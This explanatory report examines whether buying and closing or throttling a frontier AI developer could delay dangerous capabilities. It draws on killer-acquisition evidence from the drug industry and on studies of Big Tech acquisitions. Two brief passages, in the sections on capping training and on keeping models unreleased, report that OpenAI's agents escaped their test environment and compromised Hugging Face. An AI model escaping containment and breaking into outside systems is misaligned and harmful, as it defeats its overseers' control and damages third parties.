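# Buying and shelving AI developers to slow dangerous capabilities

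## What would it mean to buy an AI developer in order to slow it down?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. People who worry about where this work leads have mostly suggested slowing it through laws, treaties and agreements among the companies. Another suggestion is to buy a leading developer and then close it, or keep it running but hold it back. The purpose is to delay dangerous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help.

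Companies already buy competitors and end their projects for profit, and economists have studied how often they do it. Hardly anyone has directly analysed doing this for safety, so much of the reasoning about it relies on inference from other industries, which is sometimes tenuous.

### The parts of a developer

An AI developer consists roughly of its staff, compute, model weights, methods, customers and capital. Training a large model takes specialist staff and a great deal of compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models. Training produces the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some companies let anyone download their weights, which makes the model an open-weight model, but the leading companies mostly keep theirs secret. They also keep many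 of their methods secret, including the record of what they tried and abandoned.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026, so its size is known. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Anthropic had also signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its total fundraising so far at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand.

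Someone who buys all the shares of such a company gets its weights, written methods, cash and contracts. A buyer who wants training to stop would then have to pay for a vast amount of unused compute, unless the suppliers release it from the contracts or somebody else takes over the capacity. Takers would be easy to find. Rijo noted that Anthropic itself spent $5.0 billion in a single quarter on compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. But the most likely takers are other AI developers, and giving them more compute would work against the buyer's aim of slowing the field.

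Buying an AI developer doesn't guarantee keeping its staff, who can resign the day after the sale and take what they know with them, subject to any contract that limits what they do next. Such departures are one channel of knowledge leakage, the spread of a developer's methods or models to others. The other channels are publication, copying and theft. In a reverse acquihire, a technology firm hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. A buyer who shelves a developer risks the opposite result, owning the company after its staff have left.

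As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI also train large models, and xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). SpaceX listed its shares in June, and Parekh (2026), in the October newsletter post *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest models. Of the American companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone AI developers. To acquire one of the others, a buyer would have to persuade Google, Meta or SpaceX to sell its AI division, or buy the whole company.

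### Killing, shelving and throttling

A killer acquisition is a purchase intended to end the target's project and so prevent future competition. Economists coined the term for drug companies. A profit-seeking buyer has little reason to buy a project and then drop it unless there is overlap, meaning the project would compete with something the buyer already sells or develops.

Shelving means stopping work on a project one owns and leaving its results unused. Throttling is a milder option, in which the owner keeps the developer running but limits how fast or how far its models advance.

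A buyer motivated by safety may do exactly what a killer acquirer does, but the finances are different. A drug company that ends a competing project protects its own sales, which help pay for the purchase. A charity has no such sales, so it bears the full price. Under throttling, it probably also keeps losing money, because customers gradually leave a developer whose models fall behind.

### Where the idea comes from

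The proposal appears in so many words in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In October 2022 the podcast host Robert Wiblin asked readers for questions to put to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress; the thread is Wiblin (2022), *What should I ask Ajeya Cotra*. On 29 October a user named Greg Colbourn wanted to know how Cotra would spend $1 billion on AI safety within twelve months, or $10 billion, or $100 billion. Seven hours later Colbourn decided that even this was too modest. A buyer with enough money, Colbourn now thought, might "buy up and retire" most of the projects then working towards AGI, or at any rate the Western ones. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

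Colbourn tentatively suggested $1 trillion but gave no calculation. The merged SpaceX and xAI alone passed that valuation in February 2026. The precedents were loose too: worldwide conformity on bioethics, the curtailing of electric-car development, which Colbourn thought had set it back perhaps a decade, and talk among effective altruists of buying coal mines to limit climate change. Only the coal mines clearly involve buying something to leave it unused. Colbourn was right to ask whether new organisations would immediately fill the gap, and whether a buyer could pay researchers to sign a binding contract not to work on similar projects for a set time, but nobody in the thread answered.

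Other writers made a broader case for delay in the same months but mostly left out purchases. *Ways to buy time*, a post from November 2022, lists arguing with researchers one to one, demonstrating failures in current models, finding holes in safety proposals, holding joint events and promoting safety standards. It explicitly assumes that the pace of AI depends largely on the culture inside the major companies, so its remedies are forms of persuasion. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, another 2022 post, proposes offering individual leading researchers sums on the order of $1 million to work on making AI safe. It also warns that this could backfire by intensifying the race.

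*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counts three things as slowing down: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Grace's suggested methods include paying researchers, funders or hardware makers to stop and buying up compute, but not buying a whole developer. Grace argues at length that restraint is common, since societies have held back human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research despite their value, and guesses that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Grace claims no strong view on whether anyone should act, and sets out objections, including that the most careful developers would be slowed first.

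*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which employees of AI developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) argues that no company can slow down alone without risking its place in the race. Buying a developer would move the decision from managers who fear losing the race to an owner who is willing to lose it, but other developers would keep racing.

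### Four versions of the proposal

**Closing the developer.** The buyer ends training, takes the service offline and stores or erases the weights. The closest published proposal involves no buyer. *A frontier AI company should shut down* urges any such company to close itself and announce that it does not know how to make the technology safe, in the hope that governments and competitors would take such a costly signal seriously. The post concedes that this probably would not solve the coordination problem, and it considers the objection that a closed company does no safety research. As an alternative, it suggests spending the whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money runs out. One reader doubted that anyone would believe the announcement unless OpenAI or Anthropic made it, because from a smaller company it would look like an excuse for losing money. A purchased closure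 would probably persuade even fewer people, because the warning would come from the buyer instead of the engineers who built the models.

Buying an AI developer avoids one weakness of asking its chief executive to slow it down, which is that the company may replace the chief executive. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against plans that need the consent of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The page argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might well find a replacement. This is a good reason to doubt appeals to chief executives, but it applies much less to a new owner, who would do the hiring and firing.

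The owner could **cap training**, selling the existing models but limiting new ones by the compute used in a training run, by scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or by a minimum interval between models. Revenue would continue for a while, and staff would still have work. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in 2026. It briefly paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The owner would have to keep updating the cap, though, because better methods get more ability out of the same compute, so a limit on compute alone would become less restrictive every year.

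**Keeping its models unreleased** would mean that the developer trains as before but gives the public no access. Without access, criminals could not misuse the models and competitors could not learn from their answers. But an unreleased model can still do harm. The Hugging Face break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, without any customer's help. The developer's staff could also use an unreleased model to build its successor. Axios reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", so an owner who banned release but allowed internal use might slow progress very little.

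A stake large enough to veto decisions should cost less than the whole company, but whether one is for sale depends on how the company allocates votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects the majority of the board. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and one class carries none. An investor could therefore buy every ordinary share on the market and still be unable to outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. Shareholders also do not normally vote on training runs.

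This version needs a right, in the company's charter or in a contract, to refuse particular projects. Governments have obtained rights of this general kind. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk points to the "golden share" that U.S. Steel granted the American government, which carries a veto over key corporate decisions. The same newsletter discusses a public fund with 5% of every frontier developer, but 5% of the ordinary votes would not be enough to block a project.

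### Who might buy

A philanthropist or group of philanthropists fits the proposal best, since they have no competing product and don't need a return. The obstacle is money, and Colbourn had already wondered whether effective altruists could raise $1 trillion without relying on profits from AI.

A rival developer has more money and a commercial reason to buy, because its business overlaps almost entirely with the target's. It also has the worst incentives. If it closes the target but keeps the researchers, weights and chips, the purchase speeds up its own programme.

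Several developers might act together, each holding back only if the others do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting most of the "Pacing the Frontier" agenda only if it applies across the industry. *Ways to buy time* cites a related commitment in OpenAI's charter that involves no purchase. If another project comes close to AGI, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it.

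Governments are another possible buyer. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for turning both companies into public agencies. The agencies would run research like the national laboratories and compute like a water or power utility. Schneier and Sanders want AI to be a public good with more oversight from Congress, and a government could carry out their whole plan without slowing AI development. The current US administration does not want to slow down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, in remarks quoted by Axios, "because the Chinese won't pause."

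Any buyer who needs more than one developer also faces hold-out, where an owner refuses to sell or demands a higher price because the other purchases make its own firm more valuable by removing competitors. The last independent developer would have none left.

### Measuring success

Any version of this strategy succeeds to the extent that it delays, in months, the date when anyone in the world first reaches a given dangerous capability. Buying one company and stopping its work achieves nothing if another company reaches that capability when the first would have.

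The arithmetic is short. Call the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it the lead, *L*. Suppose the buyer acquires the developer that would have been first and sets it back by *x* months. Suppose also that the purchase speeds up the next developer by *r* months, because it picks up staff, customers or chips. The delay is then

delay = the smaller of *x* and (*L* − *r*).

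Suppose the leader would have reached the capability in March and its nearest competitor in September, so *L* is six months. Closing the leader permanently makes *x* arbitrarily large but delays the capability by at most six months. If the competitor hires the leader's best people and saves two months, the delay falls to four. If it saves eight, the world reaches the capability two months earlier than it would have without the purchase. Replacement is the progress by other developers that makes up for the progress the purchase stopped. It includes both *r* and the work those developers would have done anyway. Buying the top three developers would make *L* the gap between the first and the fourth.

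Grace complains that people arguing about AI tend to treat any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. Measuring delay in months avoids that mistake, because a four-month delay still counts. Under this measure, a buyer who withholds a finished model achieves no delay unless doing so also slows the developers who come next, because the capability arrives when training produces it, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

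## Why do firms buy rivals' projects and end them, and how often?

A firm can profit from buying a competitor's unfinished project and ending it if keeping the competitor out is worth more to the buyer than the project is worth to its owner. The best measurements come from the drug industry, where about 5% to 7% of acquisitions seem to have had this purpose. Such purchases mostly happen in markets with very few sellers. Frontier AI has more sellers than those markets, so profit alone would rarely lead one developer to buy and shelve another.

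### Questcor and Synacthen

The standard example is Questcor, the only company that sold the hormone ACTH as a treatment in the United States. Doctors use ACTH to treat infantile spasms, a rare and serious seizure disorder that begins in the first two years of life. Questcor's version, Acthar, comes from the pituitary glands of pigs. The fullest account of what Questcor did to remain the only seller is the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law. The complaint gives only the FTC's side of a lawsuit.

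Questcor bought Acthar in 2001 for $100,000 plus modest royalties, when a vial cost $40. In August 2007 it raised the price overnight from $1,650 to $23,269, and by 2017 a vial cost $34,034. Doctors in Europe and Canada treated similar patients with Synacthen Depot, a synthetic ACTH drug from Novartis. The FTC said it was available there at a fraction of Acthar's American price. Synacthen was not approved in the US and would have needed clinical trials to win approval.

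According to the FTC, Questcor had recognised Synacthen as a possible threat by 2006. It approached Novartis about buying the drug in 2009 without success, and did not try again while it believed nobody else wanted to bring Synacthen to America. Senior people at Questcor questioned whether the drug would have any positive value to the company. In October 2012, Questcor learned that another firm was trying to buy the US rights, and it soon made its own offer.

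Three other companies were negotiating with Novartis by then, and each planned to win approval for Synacthen and sell it well below Acthar's price. Questcor had only rough plans for the drug and had done little checking before it bid. It won in June 2013 by promising at least $135 million, and probably about $300 million in total. The FTC called the bid a "defensive move". Retrophin, a losing bidder, had offered $16 million, according to a lawsuit described by BioWorld, a trade news service. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the losing offers also included later payments and royalties on American sales. Questcor could afford its bid, since the guaranteed $135 million was about nine weeks of Acthar's 2013 revenue, which BioWorld put at $761.3 million.

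Questcor said instead that it wanted Synacthen for diseases Acthar did not treat. The FTC answered that the two drugs were so alike that Questcor could have tried Acthar for any of those diseases. Mallinckrodt, which bought Questcor in 2014 and paid $100 million to settle the case, told American Pharmaceutical Review that it strongly disagreed with the allegations. In July 2018 it began a mid-stage trial of Synacthen in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. It stopped the trial in December 2019 with 44 of a planned 132 patients enrolled. Mallinckrodt (2019) blamed slow recruitment, competing trials and changes in standard treatment.

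So the model case is less clear-cut than it sounds. Synacthen's owner did not leave it entirely unused, and nobody knows whether a different owner would have got it approved. One stock analyst quoted by BioWorld thought that Synacthen, if another company owned it, was "hardly a major long-term threat to Acthar". Retrophin was also developing its own synthetic ACTH drug, so buying Synacthen did not remove every potential competitor. The best evidence of Questcor's motive is that it showed little interest in owning Synacthen until another company was about to buy it.

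### Why the monopolist bids the most

Questcor had less use for Synacthen than any of the other bidders, yet it offered the most. Two older results in economics explain how this can happen. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because some of the new product's sales replace the monopolist's existing ones. Economists call this the replacement effect. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that a monopolist can gain more from keeping a newcomer out than the newcomer gains from getting in, because competition between the two lowers their total profit. This is the efficiency effect. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) combines both effects in a model of a firm that buys a project and then decides whether to finish it.

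Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million. If a newcomer finishes a competing product, the monopolist's profit falls to $40 million and the newcomer also earns $40 million. Finishing the product costs $10 million, so the newcomer would go ahead and net $30 million. If the monopolist owned the project, it would not finish it, because the product would add only $8 million to its profit. But it would pay up to $60 million for the project to keep its profit from falling to $40 million. Any price between $30 million and $60 million leaves both sides better off, and the monopolist ends the project after buying it.

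In a crowded market, the incumbent has already lost most of the profit a monopolist would be protecting. For example, it might earn $22 million without the newcomer and $18 million with it, while the newcomer would net $8 million. The incumbent would then pay at most $4 million for the newcomer, which would refuse because it could earn more by competing.

| $ million | One incumbent | Crowded market |
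|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit, newcomer stays out | 100 | 22 |
| Incumbent's profit, newcomer enters | 40 | 18 |
| Most the incumbent would pay to stop the project | 60 | 4 |
| Least the newcomer would accept | 30 | 8 |
| Does a purchase to kill pay? | Yes | No |

These figures assume that the project is certain to work. More generally, if it works with probability *p*, buying to kill pays when

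*p* × (*M* − *D*) ≥ *p* × *N* − *k* − *S*

where *M* is the incumbent's profit without the newcomer, *D* its profit with the newcomer, *N* the newcomer's profit, *k* the cost of finishing, and *S* whatever the project's remains would fetch. Take the monopolist again, with nothing to salvage, and let the project have only an even chance of working. The newcomer now expects to net $10 million, and the monopolist expects to save $30 million by stopping it. A long shot can be worth killing because it is also cheap to buy. That fits Synacthen, whose approval the FTC itself described as significantly uncertain.

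The cost of finishing the project also matters. In the original example, the monopolist kills the project only if that cost is between $8 million and $40 million. Below $8 million, it would finish the product and sell it alongside its own. Above $40 million, the newcomer would abandon the project even if no one bought it. A firm seeking profit would never kill a project that costs nothing more to complete.

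When a market has several incumbents, all of them gain if one buys the newcomer, but only the buyer pays. If the crowded market had five incumbents, each standing to lose $4 million, their combined loss would be $20 million, well over the newcomer's price of $8 million, but no single incumbent would pay that price to avoid its own loss. Cunningham and colleagues find that even when a purchase would be profitable for one firm alone, each may wait for another to act, although in their model having more possible buyers still makes a purchase more likely. A purchase made for safety has the same problem on a larger scale, because everyone who benefits from a delay can leave somebody else to pay for it.

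### What happened to 16,000 drug projects

To find out whether firms behave this way, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Drug development suits the question unusually well because projects pass through standard stages, and the commercial database used in the study keeps tracking each project after its company is acquired.

The researchers counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a product or project that treated the same disease through the same biological mechanism. For example, a purchase would overlap if a firm with a calcium-channel drug for high blood pressure bought another such drug. About 22% of the projects changed owner through an acquisition, and in nearly a quarter of those cases the purchase overlapped.

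Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers looked for development activity, such as a new trial registration or patent application, and treated its absence as a sign that the project had ended. In an average year, a project had a 19.9% chance of showing some activity. After a purchase, the chance was 17.5% if the buyer had no overlap and 13.4% if it did, which is 23.4% lower. This comparison controls for each project's fixed characteristics and for how drugs of its age and type usually develop. The two groups did not differ significantly in the three years before the purchase.

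Most of the gap came from projects that stopped at once. Most projects in the study had no further development after an acquisition, whoever the buyer was, but this outcome was 20.9% more likely with overlapping buyers, a difference of 14.9 percentage points on a base of 71.1%. Among the projects that did continue, progress was about equally frequent under both kinds of buyer, and the researchers found no evidence that overlapping buyers deliberately slowed a project down. In their model, an owner who means to sell a drug eventually has no reason to delay, because the patent lasts a fixed time and waiting only loses protected sales.

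Competition made a large difference, as the theory predicts. The researchers counted the products already on sale for the same disease with the same mechanism, and split the projects at the median of two. In the less competitive half, overlap cut the yearly chance of activity by 6.5 percentage points, or 36.3%. In the more competitive half, they found no significant effect, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about nine, so buyers may still kill projects in more competitive markets, at a lower rate.

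They also expected buyers to be more inclined to end a project when the patent on their own drug had many years left, because they would have more profit to protect. The evidence suggested this, but it came from a small sample and varied considerably with the statistical method. The results on which firms buy which projects are firmer. Firms whose own work overlapped with a project were almost four times as likely to buy it as randomly chosen firms. The effect was about two-thirds smaller, but still clear, when the comparison was with firms of similar size.

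The most suggestive finding is that overlapping deals clustered just below the size at which US law makes firms notify the competition agencies, while other deals did not. For small drug companies, that threshold was in practice about $200 million, adjusted every year. Among all drugs acquired in deals up to 5% below the threshold, 1.8% eventually reached the market and 94.6% had been abandoned by 2017. Just above it, the figures were 9.1% and 83.3%. The same comparison around a made-up threshold of $150 million showed no such difference. The two groups differ by only a handful of launches, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for overlapping deals in particular to cluster just below the threshold.

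### From a gap to a frequency

None of this directly counts killer acquisitions, because no buyer files a form stating its motive. Cunningham and colleagues get to a number by assuming that overlapping purchases come in two kinds. Some are killers, with no chance of further development. The rest are ordinary, with the same 17.5% yearly chance as projects whose buyers had no overlap. If the share of killers is *s*, then

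(1 − *s*) × 17.5% = 13.4%

and *s* is 23.4%. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7% of all purchases, so killers made up 5.3%, or about 46 acquisitions a year. If the ordinary purchases would otherwise have done as well as projects that nobody bought, at 19.9%, the share rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year. A separate calculation, which uses only the extra projects that stopped at once, gives at least 29 a year.

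The researchers consider these estimates conservative. A buyer that plans to end a project might let it run a little first, and a buyer that knows the disease well should be better than average at developing the drug, which would hide some deliberate terminations. But the estimates are conservative only if deliberate terminations explain the whole gap between the two kinds of buyer. Even by the higher estimate, about two-thirds of overlapping purchases had some other purpose.

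### Innocent explanations

The gap grew to 12.1 percentage points when the acquired company had only one drug, which suggests that it isn't caused by buyers keeping the best projects and dropping the rest. A company that acquires ten drugs at once will probably not pursue all ten, and it would naturally cut those that duplicate its own work. If that were the cause, the gap should be smaller for acquired companies with a single drug.

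Cunningham and colleagues found no evidence that buyers wanted the technology rather than the drug itself. The drugs that buyers started after a purchase were no more similar in chemical structure to the acquired drug than those they started before, and buyers did not cite its patents more often. What the inventors did afterwards did not support this explanation either. The researchers also found no sign that overlapping buyers were picking up failing projects cheaply, since these projects had not been slowing down before the sale and sold for no less than others.

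Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, still thinks regulators have relied far too heavily on this one study. His paper *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* collects objections from several lawyers and economists. One, from Amy Madl, is that a drug company may buy a similar drug as insurance. Most drugs fail in trials, so a spare is useful, but the company no longer needs it if its own drug does well. Companies would then drop many projects without any plan to suppress competition. This seems to explain projects dropped after a few years better than those that stopped on purchase, although a buyer could leave its spare idle until needed. It does not explain why the deals clustered below the notification threshold.

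Madl also argues that two drugs with the same mechanism are not always substitutes, since they may suit different patients or have different side effects. This is true, but it probably makes the study's estimate too low. If some purchases counted as overlapping posed no threat to the buyer, the effect among the rest must be larger than the average.

The most damaging objection is that a company that ends an acquired project may still use its trial data or manufacturing know-how to develop its own drug. Comparing chemical structures would not detect this, and the result might be a better medicine, sooner. Barnett raises the objection to defend such purchases. For someone hoping to slow a technology, it is a reason for caution, because much of a project's value can go into the buyer's own programme even after the project officially ends.

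Another criticism is that overlapping buyers paid no more than others on average, although a firm that buys a project to kill it should be willing to pay extra to protect its monopoly. This is weak evidence against killing, because a buyer need not pay the most it is willing to pay. In the worked example, the monopolist would pay up to $60 million, but if nobody else values the project at more than $30 million, it need pay only slightly more than that. The study predicted no price difference for the same reason.

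Ending these projects may have made little difference to patients. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that about 13 more drug projects a year would have continued without overlapping acquisitions. Barnett reports Madl's estimate that at most one of these, and perhaps none, would have reached the market, given how many drugs fail in trials. A buyer who wanted to keep new drugs off the market would therefore spend most of the money stopping projects that were going to fail anyway. The problem is probably smaller for AI, where the leading developers have regularly produced more capable models, but it would be serious for anyone buying young start-ups in the hope of acquiring the next leader early.

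Paying to end projects may also encourage people to start them. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 1988 model by Eric Rasmusen in which newcomers enter an otherwise unprofitable market because they expect the incumbent to buy them out. *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth* (Roldan-Blanco, Schmitz and Fons-Rosen, 2026) presents a model of the whole economy, fitted to American evidence, in which acquisitions encourage people to found start-ups but may also leave their ideas unused. In that model, banning killer acquisitions brings virtually no overall gain in welfare, although a ban looks attractive if one ignores how the rest of the economy responds. This result concerns welfare rather than the speed of any one technology, but it suggests that counting the projects a buyer has ended will overstate how much the buyer has slowed development.

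### What this means for AI

Frontier AI looks more like a crowded market than a monopoly. The drug study found its effect where there were few competing products, with two as the dividing line, and the United States alone has at least five frontier developers. A developer that bought a rival and closed it would pay the full price but share the abandoned customers with every remaining developer. This is an inference from another industry, and counting companies can mislead. If two developers sold nearly identical coding tools to the same customers, one might gain a lot by closing the other. In the study's model, too, the firm that buys a project to end it is always the one with the most similar product.

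Even a competitor that bought and shelved a developer for safety reasons would recover only part of the price. In the crowded-market example, the newcomer wants $8 million, and the incumbent would get back $4 million in protected profit. Such shelving is therefore unlikely to happen by itself among AI developers, and anyone who wants it will have to pay much of the cost.

Anthropic also differs from the targets in the drug study. More than half of those companies had started only one drug, and the relevant purchases were of unfinished projects with no sales. A buyer that closes such a project gives up a chance of future income, while a buyer that closed Anthropic would give up a large business with paying customers. A commercial buyer therefore has strong reason to keep such a business open, even if it bought the company to remove a threat.

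Facebook bought Instagram to gain time on its competitors. Will Rinehart, writing for the Center for Growth and Opportunity in 2023, quotes a February 2012 email in which Mark Zuckerberg proposed buying such companies and leaving their products running while Facebook copied their best ideas into its own product. "What we're really buying is time," Zuckerberg wrote. Facebook meant to use that time to get ahead, not to slow the technology itself. An AI developer that bought a competitor might well do the same.

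Patents are another reason to be careful with the comparison. Whoever buys a drug patent can stop others from selling the same compound until the patent expires. Rinehart and Barnett point out that software firms, by contrast, can usually build their own version of a competitor's idea. Cunningham and colleagues say their work is harder to extend to technology companies because patents are weaker there and keeping skilled staff is important. Rinehart adds that the 819 smaller deals by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft that the FTC examined did not bunch just below the notification threshold. Most were worth far less, typically $10 million to $25 million. This is only weak evidence that the companies were not killing projects, since deals that small escape notification anyway.

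The drug evidence is also a poor guide to throttling, because it concerns projects that ended. Cunningham and colleagues looked for throttling and found that drug buyers either stopped a project or let it continue at about the normal rate. Commercial owners of AI developers would have a similar reason not to throttle, because a model released months late may already be behind its competitors. A safety-minded owner could accept that loss, but the drug industry offers no precedent for doing so.

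## When a software or AI company is bought and its product ends, does the technology stop too?

Large technology firms discontinue most of the products they acquire, and they discontinue AI products more often than others. The technology behind the products usually lasts longer. Where researchers can trace that technology through patents, other companies keep building on it after the sale, and the buyer builds on it faster for about a year and a half before losing interest. Closing an AI developer's product would therefore not be enough to stop the work behind it.

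### How often products disappear

Bottan and Gautier (2025) provide the best count for AI in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*. They checked whether customers could still get the products of 56 AI companies that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021. They left out later purchases because they thought it was too early to judge them.

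| What became of the product | AI companies | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| Still sold under its own brand and website | 7 (13%) | 61 (19%) |
| Still available, but on the buyer's website | 3 (5%) | 38 (12%) |
| Gone, with no announcement | 41 (73%) | 156 (48%) |
| Gone, and the buyer announced it | 5 (9%) | 43 (13%) |
| Unknown | 0 | 29 (9%) |
| Total | 56 | 327 |

Of the 56 AI products, 46 (82%) ended, compared with 61% of products across industries. The real gap is probably a little smaller, because the cross-industry group includes 29 products whose outcome is unknown. Excluding them raises that group's rate to 67%.

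*Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* (De Barsy and Gautier, 2024) summarises several earlier counts, which gave lower figures. Luise Eisfeld found that buyers discontinued 57% of acquired software products under their original brand names, a figure that includes products the buyer only renamed. Affeldt and Kesler, in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (2021), found that about half of the Google Play apps bought by a technology giant were later discontinued. In a third study, the figure for the giants' purchases was 60%, and small companies' products were especially likely to be discontinued.

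These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many products would have disappeared anyway. Young software companies often fail, and those that survive often replace their first product. The drug study could compare overlapping buyers with other buyers, but these counts include no similar comparison. Bottan and Gautier acknowledge that AI companies may be more likely to fail, with or without a buyer.

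### Following the technology instead of the product

Suppose a start-up sells an app that turns voicemail into text. A large firm buys the start-up, closes the app and moves the engineers to its own voice assistant. The start-up's customers have lost a product, but speech recognition may improve faster because the same engineers have more data and compute. Bottan and Gautier think this kind of motive plausibly explains the high rate of product closures after AI acquisitions. Their data cannot confirm it, because the app's website would also go offline if the buyer had wanted to shelve the technology.

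Patent citations can help tell these cases apart, because inventors who build on a patented technology have to cite the earlier patent. If the buyer's patents keep citing the start-up's, the buyer is probably still developing the technology. Citations from other companies suggest that it is spreading.

Florian Ederer, one of the economists behind the drug study, and two colleagues used this method to look for killer acquisitions in technology. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) covers 1,190 start-up purchases by the same five giants plus Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm. The economists first asked whether a purchase slowed the whole technical field. They sorted patents in computing, electronics and related areas into 1,289 narrow fields. In 303 of them, at least one company with patents in the field was bought. They paired 275 of these 303 fields with fields that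 had no purchase but had a similar number of patents, growing at a similar rate.

The giants usually made their first purchase in fields where patenting was already rising. Afterwards, patenting grew faster than in the matched fields only where more purchases followed. Where there was a single purchase, the researchers found no significant rise or fall. If the giants had commonly bought start-ups to shut down a line of research, patenting should have fallen behind in at least some of these comparisons. But one start-up is a small part of a field, so patenting in the field can keep growing even after a promising project is shut down.

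Their second test followed the start-ups' own patents. After the sale, an acquired patent received about 1.1 more citations a year than comparable patents in the same field, a large increase given that the average patent in the sample received 0.8. The gain was still 0.85 a year when the researchers counted only citations from outside the buying firm, and 0.43 when they grouped patents that covered the same invention.

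A citation is imperfect evidence that someone used a technology, though. When Ederer and colleagues dated each citation by the new patent's application date, the rise began before the sale. When they used the grant date, citations were flat for the three years before the sale and rose afterwards. They suggest that applicants and examiners added some citations while applications were pending, perhaps because the sale had drawn attention to the start-up. This supports the view that the sale caused the increase, but it also makes the increase weaker evidence that others learned from the start-up, because an examiner can add a citation to an invention that is already finished.

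The study also matched 606 of the start-ups to their employees' online résumés. Almost 40% of employees left within a year of the sale, and about 55% had left after three years. Patents gained fewer citations when more of the staff stayed. At a start-up that kept 85% of its people, the gain was about 0.3 citations a year smaller than at one that kept the average 45%. One explanation is that people who leave take their knowledge to new employers, who then build on it. This is a guess, because the study did not trace individual ideas between jobs. If it is right, a buyer who hopes to slow a technology could undermine that aim by letting the staff leave.

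### The buyer's interest fades

De Barsy and Gautier looked more closely at what the buyers did, starting with 859 purchases by the five giants between 1996 and January 2021. Of these, 252 were of companies that already had patents. They had to limit the analysis to purchases made by May 2014 so that they could follow each patent for three years after the sale and still allow time for newer patents to appear. That left 541 patents from 80 companies.

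The buyer cited each patent about 0.09 times a month before the sale and 0.18 times a month afterwards. Part of that rise reflects the age of the patents and general trends in the industry. After adjusting for both, the purchase was associated with a 35% increase in the buyer's citations, or 48% in a comparison with patents the giants cited but never bought.

The buyer's citations climbed to more than 50% above their level at the time of the sale, but began to fall after about 18 months, until the purchase no longer had a significant effect. Other companies' citations rose by up to 50% and kept rising for two and a half years after the sale. This is evidence against one explanation De Barsy and Gautier considered, that the technology had matured and left little more to develop, because other companies should then have lost interest too.

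The pattern also depended on how close the technology was to the buyer's main business. The researchers called a field "core" if the buyer held at least 1% of that year's patents in it. The early burst came mostly from technologies outside the core fields, and the later decline mostly from technologies inside them. The difference was not significant in any single quarter, so this evidence is only suggestive.

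They offer a commercial explanation. A giant that sees a start-up as a threat may begin work on its own version, then buy the start-up because its own version failed, or because that version succeeded and the start-up is the only competitor left. Research takes time to produce a patent application, so some of the burst of patent applications after the sale may come from work that began before it. Once the threat is gone, the giant has less reason to continue the work.

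This study includes only patents that the buyer cited at least once during the four years around the sale, so it leaves out any technology that a giant bought and never used. It therefore shows how interest fades in technologies that buyers did use, but not how often buyers shelved a technology from the first day.

### Shelving or neglect?

Innovation can decline after a purchase even if nobody wants it to. A research team may lose its budget to a more urgent project or need several departments to approve every decision. *Slack Acquisitions* (Corradi, 2026) defines a slack acquisition as one in which the buyer acquires valuable knowledge and then underuses it, delays its use or integrates it badly, without planning to eliminate a competitor. The summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog lists Microsoft's purchase of Danger, Google's of Bump, Apple's of Lala and Amazon's of Yap as examples, ranging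 from outright shelving to partial use.

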